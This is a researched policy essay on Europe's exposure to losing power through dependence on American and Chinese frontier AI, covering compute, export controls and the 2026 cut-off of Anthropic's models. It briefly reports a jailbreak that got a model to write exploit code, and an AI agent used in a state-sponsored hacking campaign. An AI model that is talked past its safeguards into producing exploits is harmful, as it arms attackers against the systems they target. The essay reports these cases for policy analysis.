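# Europe's possible loss of power to advanced AI, and what national governments can do about it

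## What it would mean for Europe to lose influence, and where it stands in AI

The most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier models, come from a handful of companies in the United States and China. Europeans use these systems widely but build almost none of them. Many researchers and politicians argue that this dependence could cost European countries wealth, security and political influence. Others think this concern is exaggerated or leads governments to focus on the wrong problem. Those who share the concern disagree about the remedy: some want Europe to bargain for guaranteed access to foreign models, some want it to build its own, some want it to rely less on such models, and some would rather limit the race to develop them by treaty.

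A country is disempowered when it lastingly loses the ability to shape its own economy, security and laws, or to influence other states. (Writers on AI safety also use the word for humanity as a whole losing control to AI systems. That is a separate risk, and Americans would share it.)

One worry is relative decline, which happens when other countries grow faster. Britain's share of the world economy shrank through the twentieth century while most Britons grew richer, and no foreign government wrote British law as a result. A harsher outcome is subordination, in which another government or company can dictate terms because it can withhold something the country cannot do without. Avoiding one of these can lead to the other. A country that ran its whole economy on American AI might keep pace with American growth but also give the US government a means of coercion, while a country that refused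 foreign AI would escape that pressure but might grow poorer.

Depending on other countries makes a country subordinate only when the dependence is lopsided enough. Chatham House, a London policy institute, judges that even the United States and China cannot be self-sufficient in AI, because the supply chains cross too many borders. In a 2019 article on "weaponized interdependence", the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how lopsided dependence gives governments power. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, since each newcomer gains most by joining where everyone else already is. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, or use it as a chokepoint by shutting an opponent out.

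The usual example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging network that banks use to instruct cross-border payments. In 2012 it cut off Iranian banks, on EU orders and under threat of American sanctions. In November 2018 it suspended Iranian banks again, after the United States alone had reimposed sanctions and European governments had objected. SWIFT followed American policy against European wishes, so a company's location does not reliably show who controls it.

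### How AI could cause either kind of loss

Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) set out the concern at length in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a joint report by the research institute RAND Europe and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and ask what would happen to Europe if it does not build AGI. They fear that Europe will have to choose between deep dependence on foreign systems and economic and strategic marginalisation, the dilemma described above.

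The first channel is economic growth. The supply of human labour limits how fast an economy can expand, and machines that did the same work more cheaply would lift that limit. Countries with AGI could then outgrow countries without it. In a world of "AGI-makers and AGI-takers", the makers could also shape everyone else's growth by deciding who gets access and on what terms. How much this matters depends on how far AI raises growth, which economists still dispute. Daron Acemoglu of MIT expects AI to add a total of 1.1 to 1.6 per cent to GDP over ten years, while others forecast growth well above 10 per cent a year. A country that missed the entire gain Acemoglu expects would lose little, whereas an economy growing at 10 per cent a year would be 2.6 times its original size after a decade.

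European states would also lose tax revenue. Negele and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI replaces most paid work, wages collapse, and income moves to the owners of models, data and compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on). European states draw much of their revenue from wages and payrolls. If the new owners were in California, a good part of the tax base would move there.

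Claims about AI's military effects range from modest to extreme. Better intelligence analysis, cheaper logistics and large swarms of autonomous weapons would all help the side that had them. Some authors go further and expect a decisive advantage like that of the 1991 Gulf War, when a technologically superior coalition routed the world's fourth-largest army in weeks. Critics answer that Iraq's poor training, command and morale explain much of that defeat. Negele and colleagues partly agree with the critics, noting that inventions have rarely overturned a military balance abruptly.

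Of the ways Europe could lose influence through AI, dependence on others for cyber defence has the most evidence so far. In September 2025 the American developer Anthropic detected a spying campaign against roughly thirty organisations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. An AI agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Defenders may come to need models as good as the attackers'. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) divides the world into producer states, in practice the United States and China, and dependent states, which is everyone else. A producer state can revoke access to its models in days, as the United States showed in June 2026. The paper still calls dependent states' exposure prospective, since most successful intrusions exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default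 passwords.

The last channel is EU law, which binds any company that sells in the EU. Companies often apply EU rules worldwide because making separate versions of a product costs money. Most leading AI developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. This influence lasts as long as losing European customers would hurt a company more than losing its product would hurt Europe. Once European hospitals, ministries and factories depend on a foreign model, a regulator that barred it would also harm Europe's economy.

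### The RAND Europe diagnosis and its dates

Negele and colleagues found Europe unprepared in three respects. First, its governments knew too little about frontier AI. The EU's AI Office started with €46 million, less than half the initial funding of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Germany had no equivalent body. Second, Europe was weak in most of the inputs to AI and had little leverage over those who were stronger. Third, its plans were scattered and thinly funded. Of the €200 billion that the EU hoped to mobilise through its InvestAI programme, about €7 billion was new public money.

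How urgent this is depends on when AGI might arrive. One analysis puts the plausible window between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. It first compared forecasts, which vary enormously. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 25 per cent chance by the early 2030s and 50 per cent by the 2040s. The forecasting site Metaculus gave even odds by 2031, while a 2023 review of formal models gave a median in the 2080s. The analysis then checked whether a shortage of chips, power, data or ideas would halt progress before then, and found none that looked decisive. It offers the window as a scenario to plan for and does not claim that AGI is likely by a given year.

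Their evidence stops in November 2025. They listed long tasks that need planning as one weakness of the models of the time, and models have become a good deal better at such tasks since. In July 2026 British and American government evaluators reported results on a simulated break-in to a corporate network that would take a human expert about twenty hours. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, completed it in six or seven attempts out of ten. Such progress makes the early end of the window, or a date before it, more likely. The supply of chips gives some reason to expect a later date. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future in AI, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 2.2-fold a year, down from 3.4-fold historically, and projects that growth will slow further.

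### How a frontier model is made and run

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are adjusted during training. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the model learns general patterns by imitating an enormous collection of text, code and images. In the second, post-training, it attempts difficult problems at length, other software checks its answers, and the developer reinforces the reasoning that led to correct ones.

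Inference means running a finished model. Every answer uses computing time, and harder questions use more because current models reason at length before they reply. Most users send requests over the internet to a data centre run by the developer or a cloud company, so a supplier can cut off their access. With open-weight models, however, the developer publishes the parameters, and anyone with enough compute can run a copy that nobody can recall.

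All of this takes specialised chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each and remain scarce, as the research group Epoch AI explains in its *Topic Overview* (2026). It also takes electricity to run the chips, capital to buy them before any revenue arrives, data to learn from, and researchers who can get more out of the same hardware. The pace makes it hard for a latecomer to catch up. Negele and colleagues collected figures showing that the computing power used in frontier training runs had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Better methods meanwhile halved the computing needed for a given result every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. Together, these gains multiply to about fifteenfold a year. A European developer that matched the leaders today and then stood still would be behind by that factor a year later.

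### Europe's share of the inputs

Only one of the 64 top language models is European, Soumaya Keynes writes in The Straits Times' *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (2026). Negele and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that the best models from the French developer Mistral trailed the leading models by six to twelve months.

The often-quoted shares of the world's compute, 5 per cent for Europe and 80 per cent for the United States, do not come from a single measurement. Europe 2031 gives the 5 per cent as an assumption for the whole continent, not only the EU, down from the 6 to 7 per cent that analysts reported for early 2025. Negele and colleagues give nearly 5 per cent for the EU, 75 for the United States and 14 for China, using a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers and over-represents government machines. The nearest source for the 80 per cent is a remark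 by Christophe Fouquet, chief executive of the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, reported by Zafar (2026) in *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race*. Fouquet was talking about the American share of purchases of advanced chips, which differs from the share installed in the United States.

EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026) gives better figures. With data retrieved on 24 November, it puts the EU's 27 members at 5.1 per cent of the world's AI chip compute, the United States at 72 per cent, China at 9.9 per cent and Britain at 1.2 per cent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate from customs records, which gives the same American share and about 10 per cent for China. The two sources agree so closely that they may well share data, so the second is only weak confirmation of the first. The earlier figure of 5 per cent for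 the EU is therefore about right, but the 80 per cent for the United States is about eight points too high for chips in place. For comparison, the EU produces around 17 per cent of world GDP.

| Measure (EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute) | EU27 | United States | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip compute per million people, in thousands of Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent | 3.1 | 58 | 2026 |
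| Supercomputer capacity per million people, in petaflops | 10.5 | 21.8 | 2026 |
| Capacity of all data centres, in gigawatts | 12 | 39 | 2025 |
| Large-scale AI models per million people | 0.06 | 0.65 | 2025 |

The table shows that the EU has almost a third of America's data-centre capacity and about half its supercomputing per head, but only about a nineteenth of its AI chips per head. Europe built plenty of ordinary computing and then largely missed the growth in AI computing. Europe 2031 puts the continent's AI data centres at about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and expects almost 21 by 2031. Because everyone else is building too, Europe's share would rise to 8 per cent in 2028 and then fall to slightly above 5 per cent in 2031.

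Counting data centres by location also overstates Europe's position, because one in Ireland counts as European even if an American company owns it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Europe trails the United States as far in capital as it does in chips. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford University figures reported by MeriTalk, a technology news site. EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute estimate that the EU's private AI investment that year was about 5 per cent of the American level relative to GDP, and treat this as a lower bound. One reason, which predates AI, is that Europe has a much smaller pool of money that can wait years for a return. EU pension funds held assets worth about 32 per cent of GDP in 2022, against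 142 per cent in the United States.

The available comparison of electricity prices dates from 2023, when industrial users in the EU paid 158 per cent more than American ones, according to figures cited by Negele and colleagues. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was still raising European prices then, and the average includes the Nordic countries, which have cheap hydropower and host most of Europe's AI compute today. Price may also matter less than it appears to. A planned one-gigawatt campus in France, listed in Epoch AI's cluster data, would hold about 500,000 chips, or two kilowatts per chip. A price gap of ten cents per kilowatt-hour would therefore add around €1,750 a year to the cost of running a chip that sells for tens of thousands. Delay is probably the bigger handicap. Negele and colleagues report that approval for a new data centre takes about 48 months on average, long enough for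 several generations of models to be released and replaced.

Europe trains researchers well but loses many of the best. In 2022, continental Europe employed about 8 per cent of the world's top AI researchers and Britain another 8 per cent, while a majority worked in American organisations. The tracker from EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute shows that a larger share of students graduate in science and engineering in the EU than in the United States, but that the EU's share of top-tier AI researchers is only a fifth of the American share. Talent is nevertheless the input to AI where the trend has turned most clearly in Europe's favour. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records an 89 per cent fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States, including an 80 per cent fall in the last year alone. But the United States still has more AI talent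 than any other country, and the fall does not by itself show that the people who stayed put are in Europe.

Europe's manufacturers and hospitals hold detailed records that web crawlers cannot reach. These records were once expected to give Europe an advantage, but they remain fragmented and little used. EU privacy law also limits how companies can reuse data they collected for another purpose, and Meta paused AI training on European users' data in June 2024 after complaints and a regulator's intervention. Developers now rely heavily on data generated by AI systems. Producing it requires chips, so a shortage of compute also limits the supply of data.

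Europe is strong at both ends of the AI supply chain, in using AI and in making the machines that produce advanced chips. EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute find that business adoption of AI is level with the United States and individual use of generative AI is slightly higher, though the underlying surveys use different definitions. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. It relies on specialist suppliers such as the German optics maker Zeiss. The Japanese firms Nikon and Canon spent billions trying to build a rival machine and failed. The AI boom therefore reaches Europe through its factories. The Straits Times reported that Dutch machinery output in September 2026 was 43 per cent higher than a year earlier, and that ASML's success accounted for much of the rise.

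A government that hosts such a company does not necessarily control it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) maps the positions that countries hold in the AI supply chain. It links firms headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions, and activity on Swiss territory to one. The report adds that neither a headquarters nor a factory is enough to give a government control. ASML depends on an American laser division and on American technology, so US export law can apply to it. Pressure from Washington led the Dutch government to block sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China.

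## How the United States has restricted access to advanced AI

US export controls require a company to get a government licence before it supplies certain technologies to foreigners. The law behind them can apply to ASML's machines, and it also covers the chips that run AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration used it to ration chips, even among EU members, but the Trump administration dropped the plan before companies had to comply. In June 2026 the Trump administration applied the law to AI models for the first time, with an order that barred all foreigners from two models and lasted eighteen days.

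### The chip caps of January 2025

The AI diffusion rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It was meant to keep advanced chips from reaching China through other countries, and it sorted countries into three tiers. The 18 close allies in the top tier could import AI chips without limit. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, an analysis by the Polish Institute of International Affairs, counts ten EU members among them, including France, Germany and the Netherlands. Most other countries were in the middle tier, and each could import about 50,000 high-end chips between 2025 and 2027. Countries in the bottom tier, including China and Russia, could import almost none.

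The European Parliament (2025) listed seventeen EU members in the middle tier: Austria, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and the thirteen countries that have joined the EU since 2004 (Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia). Outside the EU, Britain was in the top tier, while Polskie Radio's *U.S. AI chip export curbs place Poland in ‘second tier’* (2025) lists Switzerland in the middle tier.

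The caps would have mattered most for very large data centres. Microsoft alone reportedly bought 485,000 of Nvidia's leading chips in 2024 (Euronews, 2025), almost ten times what Poland could have imported in three years without a special licence. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap (Notes from Poland, 2025), so small buyers would hardly have been affected. Public research computing was more exposed. According to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions*, five of the nine supercomputers the EU had commissioned were in middle-tier countries, and the EU planned three more in Greece, Poland and Hungary.

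Members of the European Parliament complained that the rule split the EU's single market. The European Commission argued that Washington should see the EU as an "economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

The rule also required licences to export the parameters of the largest closed models, meaning those whose developers do not publish their parameters. It did not apply to open-weight models or to people who used a closed model over the internet, since those users never receive the parameters.

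The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its requirements became binding. It formally repealed the rule only in November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that no one ever enforced it. The caps therefore probably kept few chips from Europe. But the US government had been prepared to rank EU members by how much it trusted them, and European states had been unable to stop it from doing so.

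### Claude Mythos and Europe's wait for access

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a few dozen organisations an early version of its Claude Mythos model, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems. The company considered the model too dangerous for public release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Anthropic did not offer the EU access to Mythos until early June, after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). No export control applied to Mythos that spring, so a private company's choice of partners was enough to delay the EU's access. Britain had a closer working relationship with Anthropic, and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards of the next version in the weeks before launch.

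Meanwhile, the US government was creating a way to inspect models before release. An executive order of 2 June invites developers to submit their most capable models for up to 30 days of security review. Chatham House reports that the review period was 90 days until companies lobbied against it. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against requests to help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

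### The letter of 12 June 2026

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the US government. At 5:21pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer.

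Lawyers call such a document an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses it to tell one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement is binding immediately, without public notice or consultation. The department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

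Anthropic now needed a licence before it could provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. A French engineer working at Anthropic in San Francisco on a temporary visa lost access, as did a customer in Paris. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available, as Anthropic told customers that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

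The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation covers exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against all foreigners regardless of country.

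It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export, since the parameters stay on the developer's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of software as outside export law. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked the power to regulate it.

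The department could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on an American model's answers, so access amounts to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak, because existing rules do not count potential access alone as a release of a technology. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government, because some of a model's answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled information. But that would justify a ban on all foreign access only if the model's safeguards failed to block such answers.

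Legion, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. Anthropic chose to negotiate, and the department lifted the controls a week after Legion filed. Doubts about the order's legality therefore did not protect European users while it was in force.

The government and the company also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the bypass made Fable usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes later tests in which every other model the company tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. These are Anthropic's own tests of its own product, but if the results are right, the order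 did not keep this particular capability from China.

Safety may not have been the only reason for the June order. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over limits on military use of its models, and the two sides were still in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein also cites reports that the administration had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable cyber capabilities.

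### How access returned

On 14 June the European Commission said that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. A day later Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", as Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reported. The Commission had used almost the same words seventeen months earlier to protest against the chip caps. Virkkunen added that Europe was a trusted partner and that the episode showed its need for technological sovereignty.

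At the G7 summit that week, the United States and European countries discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models, but the talks produced no guarantee for the EU. Nick Reiners of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank in Washington, reports in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (2026) that the EU's most senior digital official then asked for assured access to chips and models when the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. The official did not receive even an informal promise.

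On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption covered about 100 organisations, according to Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026), and Chatham House notes that all were American. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place until the Commerce Department lifted all the controls on 30 June.

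| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | About 100 approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | General public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks on adding foreign partners |

Europeans therefore regained the public model on 1 July, at the same time as Americans, but not necessarily Mythos 5, the stronger tool for cyber defence. Anthropic was still discussing with the US government which foreign partners could have it. Chatham House wrote on 2 July that the EU would presumably regain access.

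To settle the dispute, Anthropic trained an additional filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. It also promised the US government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about misuse, and computing power for government testing. Allied governments received no comparable promise, although Anthropic hoped the arrangement might become a template for coordination between countries.

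### Controls since the summer

OpenAI faced similar pressure without a formal order. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), the company said that such a process should not become the long-term default. The review scheme of 2 June is officially voluntary, but a developer that declines to take part now knows that an export control could follow within hours. Taking part does not guarantee protection from such a control either, since Anthropic had let the government test Fable before launch.

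Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts a more lasting arrangement in which different countries receive different versions of the same American model. A similar arrangement existed for a few days in late June, when approved American organisations had access to Mythos 5 and foreign ones did not. Ordinary Americans had no access either, so nationality was only one of the conditions for using the model.

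The clearest later tightening was on chips. The rule that repealed the diffusion caps took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. This applies worldwide, so supplying such chips to a European operator with large Chinese customers requires an American licence. The rule also imposes a general licence requirement on chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. No European country is on that list, but the Commerce Secretary can add others, and the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens further restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

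### The dispute over the "kill switch"

Many Europeans took the June order as proof that the United States has a "kill switch" for AI. Woodward and Rogoyski say the order showed that a country producing AI models can withdraw them without notice, even from allies, which had been only a theoretical risk before June. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost a service they were paying for and had no contractual remedy.

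Reiners thinks the fear is overblown. He says officials reacted hastily to an alleged jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and used export controls because they had no other tool available. If the White House wanted to coerce its allies, it could do so with less harm to American companies. He also notes that in 2025 the administration relaxed its limits on selling Nvidia chips to China, reasoning that a shortage would only push Chinese buyers towards the local supplier Huawei. The same reasoning should make Washington reluctant to drive Europeans away from American models.

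Much of this disagreement arises because Woodward and Rogoyski describe what the US government is able to do, while Reiners describes what it wanted. The record supports both. The government stopped the use of two commercial models worldwide within hours, on untested legal authority. But it made no demand of any European state, it cut off Americans as well, and it relented once Anthropic had addressed the reported flaw. The pressure over SWIFT, by contrast, served a deliberate policy towards Iran. The June restrictions are therefore little evidence of whether Washington would withhold models to win a dispute with Europe, or of how long it could bear the commercial cost. They also do not show what a long and complete cut-off would do, because users lost only two new models for under three weeks and older ones kept running.

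Reiners's reassurance depends heavily on that commercial cost, which could fall. The June order affected American customers only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. HSF Kramer notes that while the order was in force, the company changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. A developer that can identify its users' nationality could obey a future order by disconnecting only foreigners. It would still lose foreign revenue and trust, but American businesses would have less reason to press for the order to be lifted quickly.

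He is too gloomy when he writes that American controls on frontier models have only tightened since the G7 summit. The report he cites dates from 13 June, before the summit, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable and Mythos two weeks after the summit. Unpredictability may be the more lasting problem for European governments. Within a single month, the administration created a voluntary review, banned foreign access to two models, exempted a list of American organisations and then removed the ban. A hospital or ministry that builds its work around one model has to plan for similar sudden changes, whatever the motive.

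### Models that developers keep to themselves

Developers can also restrict access without any government order by not releasing their best models. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April because it judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient. It released a public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Developers that find no adequate safeguards for later models could keep them internal for much longer.

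If AI developers never sell some of their models, Europe could fall behind the developers, which would use those models in their research, and behind the US government. Chatham House reports that Anthropic engineers were already helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries, and Anthropic has since promised American officials expanded early access to its most capable new models. Europe would not fall behind most American businesses for this reason, because they would lack access to the unsold models too. A European government that secured equal treatment for every product on sale would still have no claim to these models.

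## The case for bargaining for guaranteed access

After the June order, European officials asked Washington for assured access to American models but did not get a promise. Some researchers think Europe won't get one until it has more to offer. They want European countries to make themselves indispensable to the AI industry and then use that position to bargain for guaranteed access. Their aim is leverage, the ability to change another state's decision by offering or withholding something it needs.

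Papers that make this case call countries in Europe's position "AI middle powers", meaning advanced economies that host no frontier developer but have a market, an industry or a place in the supply chain that others need. Most of these papers assume that such countries will not build a leading model of their own soon.

### The Europe 2031 scenario

The best-known version of the argument is *Europe 2031* (2026), a work of fiction that a small group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors released on 11 June, the day before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. The 18,000-word story follows a European Commission official who cannot get her bosses to take AI seriously, as Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026) describes. One co-author, Daan Juijn, also co-wrote the RAND Europe report, so the two works are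 not independent warnings.

Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) describes a scenario in which each loss sets up the next. In 2027 criminals get an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos, and European organisations that have switched to weaker European AI suffer the worst ransomware attacks. The attacks ease only when the United States and China ban open-weight frontier models, which leaves Europe more dependent on closed American ones. In 2028 the US government presses the Dutch government to stop ASML selling its older machines to China, and the Dutch give in without Europe getting anything in return.

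By 2029 compute is so scarce that the US government rations frontier AI by country. Most of Europe lands in the second tier, and American cloud companies halve its allocation. The EU tries to use its strongest trade-retaliation law, the "trade bazooka", but too few member states vote for it. The gap between American and European growth widens. In 2030 the leading American AI company buys struggling European carmakers and toolmakers for their floor space and industrial data, and turns car plants into robot factories. Unemployment rises, the tax base shrinks and French debt spirals. By 2031 ASML is Europe's only remaining leverage. The White House sees Europe drifting towards China and issues an ultimatum demanding control of the company. Europe can become an American protectorate, side with China or try to manage alone.

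Rationing by country has a precedent in the chip caps of January 2025, which also sorted EU members into tiers. The later steps are much more speculative. If shortage, rationing, diverging growth, foreign buy-outs and the ultimatum each had a 70 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones had happened, the full sequence would have a 17 per cent chance. The group accepts that it "almost certainly got things wrong" and does not offer the story as a prediction. Europe could also lose influence in fewer steps.

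A more basic complaint is that the story's assumptions are hidden. Critics say it assumes that an economy without the newest models falls badly behind, that cheaper copies never come close enough to help, that no agreement can slow the race, and that data centres on European soil would weaken American power over Europe even though the developers stay American. Someone who doubted these assumptions could write an equally coherent story in which Europe sacrifices its environmental and labour standards to attract data centres and remains just as dependent. In its notes, the group answers only part of this complaint, saying it deliberately focused on sovereignty because Europe needs influence before it can do anything about AI's other dangers. The group also published the data behind its compute forecast, which makes the forecast much easier to check than the story's political claims.

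### How the compute forecast works

*Europe 2031* starts with about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres worldwide at the beginning of 2026. It bases later growth on a projection from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the similar scenario *AI 2027*. That projection reached 435 gigawatts by 2030. *Europe 2031* assumes slower growth, mainly because chipmakers cannot get lithography machines fast enough, and arrives at about 370 gigawatts in 2031.

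It then checks the 370-gigawatt figure against ASML's output. About 700 extreme-ultraviolet machines should exist by 2031, enough in theory to make chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI compute from 2026 onwards. Other uses and other shortages would keep much of that capacity from going to AI. If half of it did, the machines could still make chips for 390 to 430 gigawatts, so 370 is physically possible.

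The regional shares rest on weaker evidence. For Europe, the group added up existing and announced AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts. It assumed that China would have 15 per cent of the 2031 total and the rest of the world about 11 per cent, which left a little under 70 per cent for the United States. The group concedes that its European list may be incomplete, and it probably is. If 30 gigawatts grew 2.2-fold during 2026, the world would have 66 by December, and the 2 gigawatts on the list would be 3 per cent of that. The November tracker from EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute puts the EU alone at 5.1 per cent. Future European capacity also depends on a few large projects. AI World, which keeps a separate count, finds that the ten biggest account for more than half of Europe's planned capacity.

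The forecast also covers only supply, while a shortage depends on demand as well. *Sovereign AI* (Schaubroeck, 2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that demand for all data centres will reach about 220 gigawatts in 2030. AI would account for about 70 per cent of that, or 154 gigawatts, rising to 210 in McKinsey's fastest case. Europe 2031's growth rates imply a supply of about 300 gigawatts for AI in the same year. McKinsey counts only the computing equipment, which may explain some of the gap. But if both forecasts were right, the supply of AI compute would far exceed demand, and nobody would need to ration it. Rationing would therefore require demand to grow much faster than McKinsey expects.

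Some of the deals in the story have already faltered. TechDefused's *Europe 2031 scenario goes viral and refocuses debate on EU AI sovereignty* lists a $100 billion agreement between OpenAI and Nvidia that collapsed in February, a $300 billion pact between OpenAI and Oracle that looks doubtful, and a Texas data-centre project that OpenAI left. The group anticipated this objection and replies that the failure of individual companies would not change the imbalance between Europe and the United States. That is reasonable, since another American buyer can take over the chips. A general fall in demand would damage the argument more, because it would remove both the shortage and the American companies' need for European sites.

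### The five recommendations

The group ends with five proposals:

1. Europe should invest in data centres, energy and semiconductors on a scale it has never attempted in peacetime, with special economic zones and much faster permits. American companies would help to build the data centres, on terms that keep them under European jurisdiction and guarantee access to frontier AI.
2. The Netherlands, Germany and France should form a small coalition with countries such as Norway, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and use their combined supply-chain positions to secure access or demand safer models.
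3. Labour law should follow Denmark's "flexicurity", which makes it easier for firms to dismiss workers and gives those workers income support and retraining.
4. Europe should build on its strengths in robotics and industrial AI, screen foreign purchases of its manufacturers, and open industrial data to its own developers.
5. Politicians and social movements should offer voters an attractive picture of life with AI, since fear of decline will not carry the other reforms.

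The coalition would combine positions that are fragile on their own: ASML's machines, South Korean memory chips, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data, and British talent and security expertise. Judith Dada, another co-author, outlined it in The Economist after the June order, according to guywj's *The Future's Not Set*.

Compute is the expensive part of the plan for European independence, and its cost explains why the plan relies so heavily on American money. In the story's epilogue, a more successful Europe reaches 15 per cent of world AI compute by 2031. That would be about 56 gigawatts, 35 more than the group expects on current plans. *Money talks* (tokenandoai, 2026) puts the cost of one gigawatt at $50 billion to $75 billion, so the extra capacity would cost between $1.8 trillion and $2.6 trillion. The European Commission hopes to mobilise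 €200 billion for data centres by 2036, mostly from private investors. Juijn told Science|Business that the big American cloud companies spend that much in one quarter.

The group thinks a European building boom would mostly redistribute chips, rather than also speed up the race to more dangerous AI as some critics fear, because factories already make nearly as many chips as they can. About nine percentage points of Europe's gain would come out of the American share.

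### Leicht's bottleneck strategy

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, advised the group, which says his input "heavily shaped the final storyline". His essays give the reasoning behind it. He argues that when intelligence becomes cheap, whatever still limits production becomes more valuable. If AI designed a thousand promising drugs, the world would be short of laboratories to test them and plants to make them. He thinks countries should find such a bottleneck in their own economy, expand its capacity, and use it to bargain. The Netherlands has lithography, South Korea and Japan have robotics, and Germany has factories and the data they produce.

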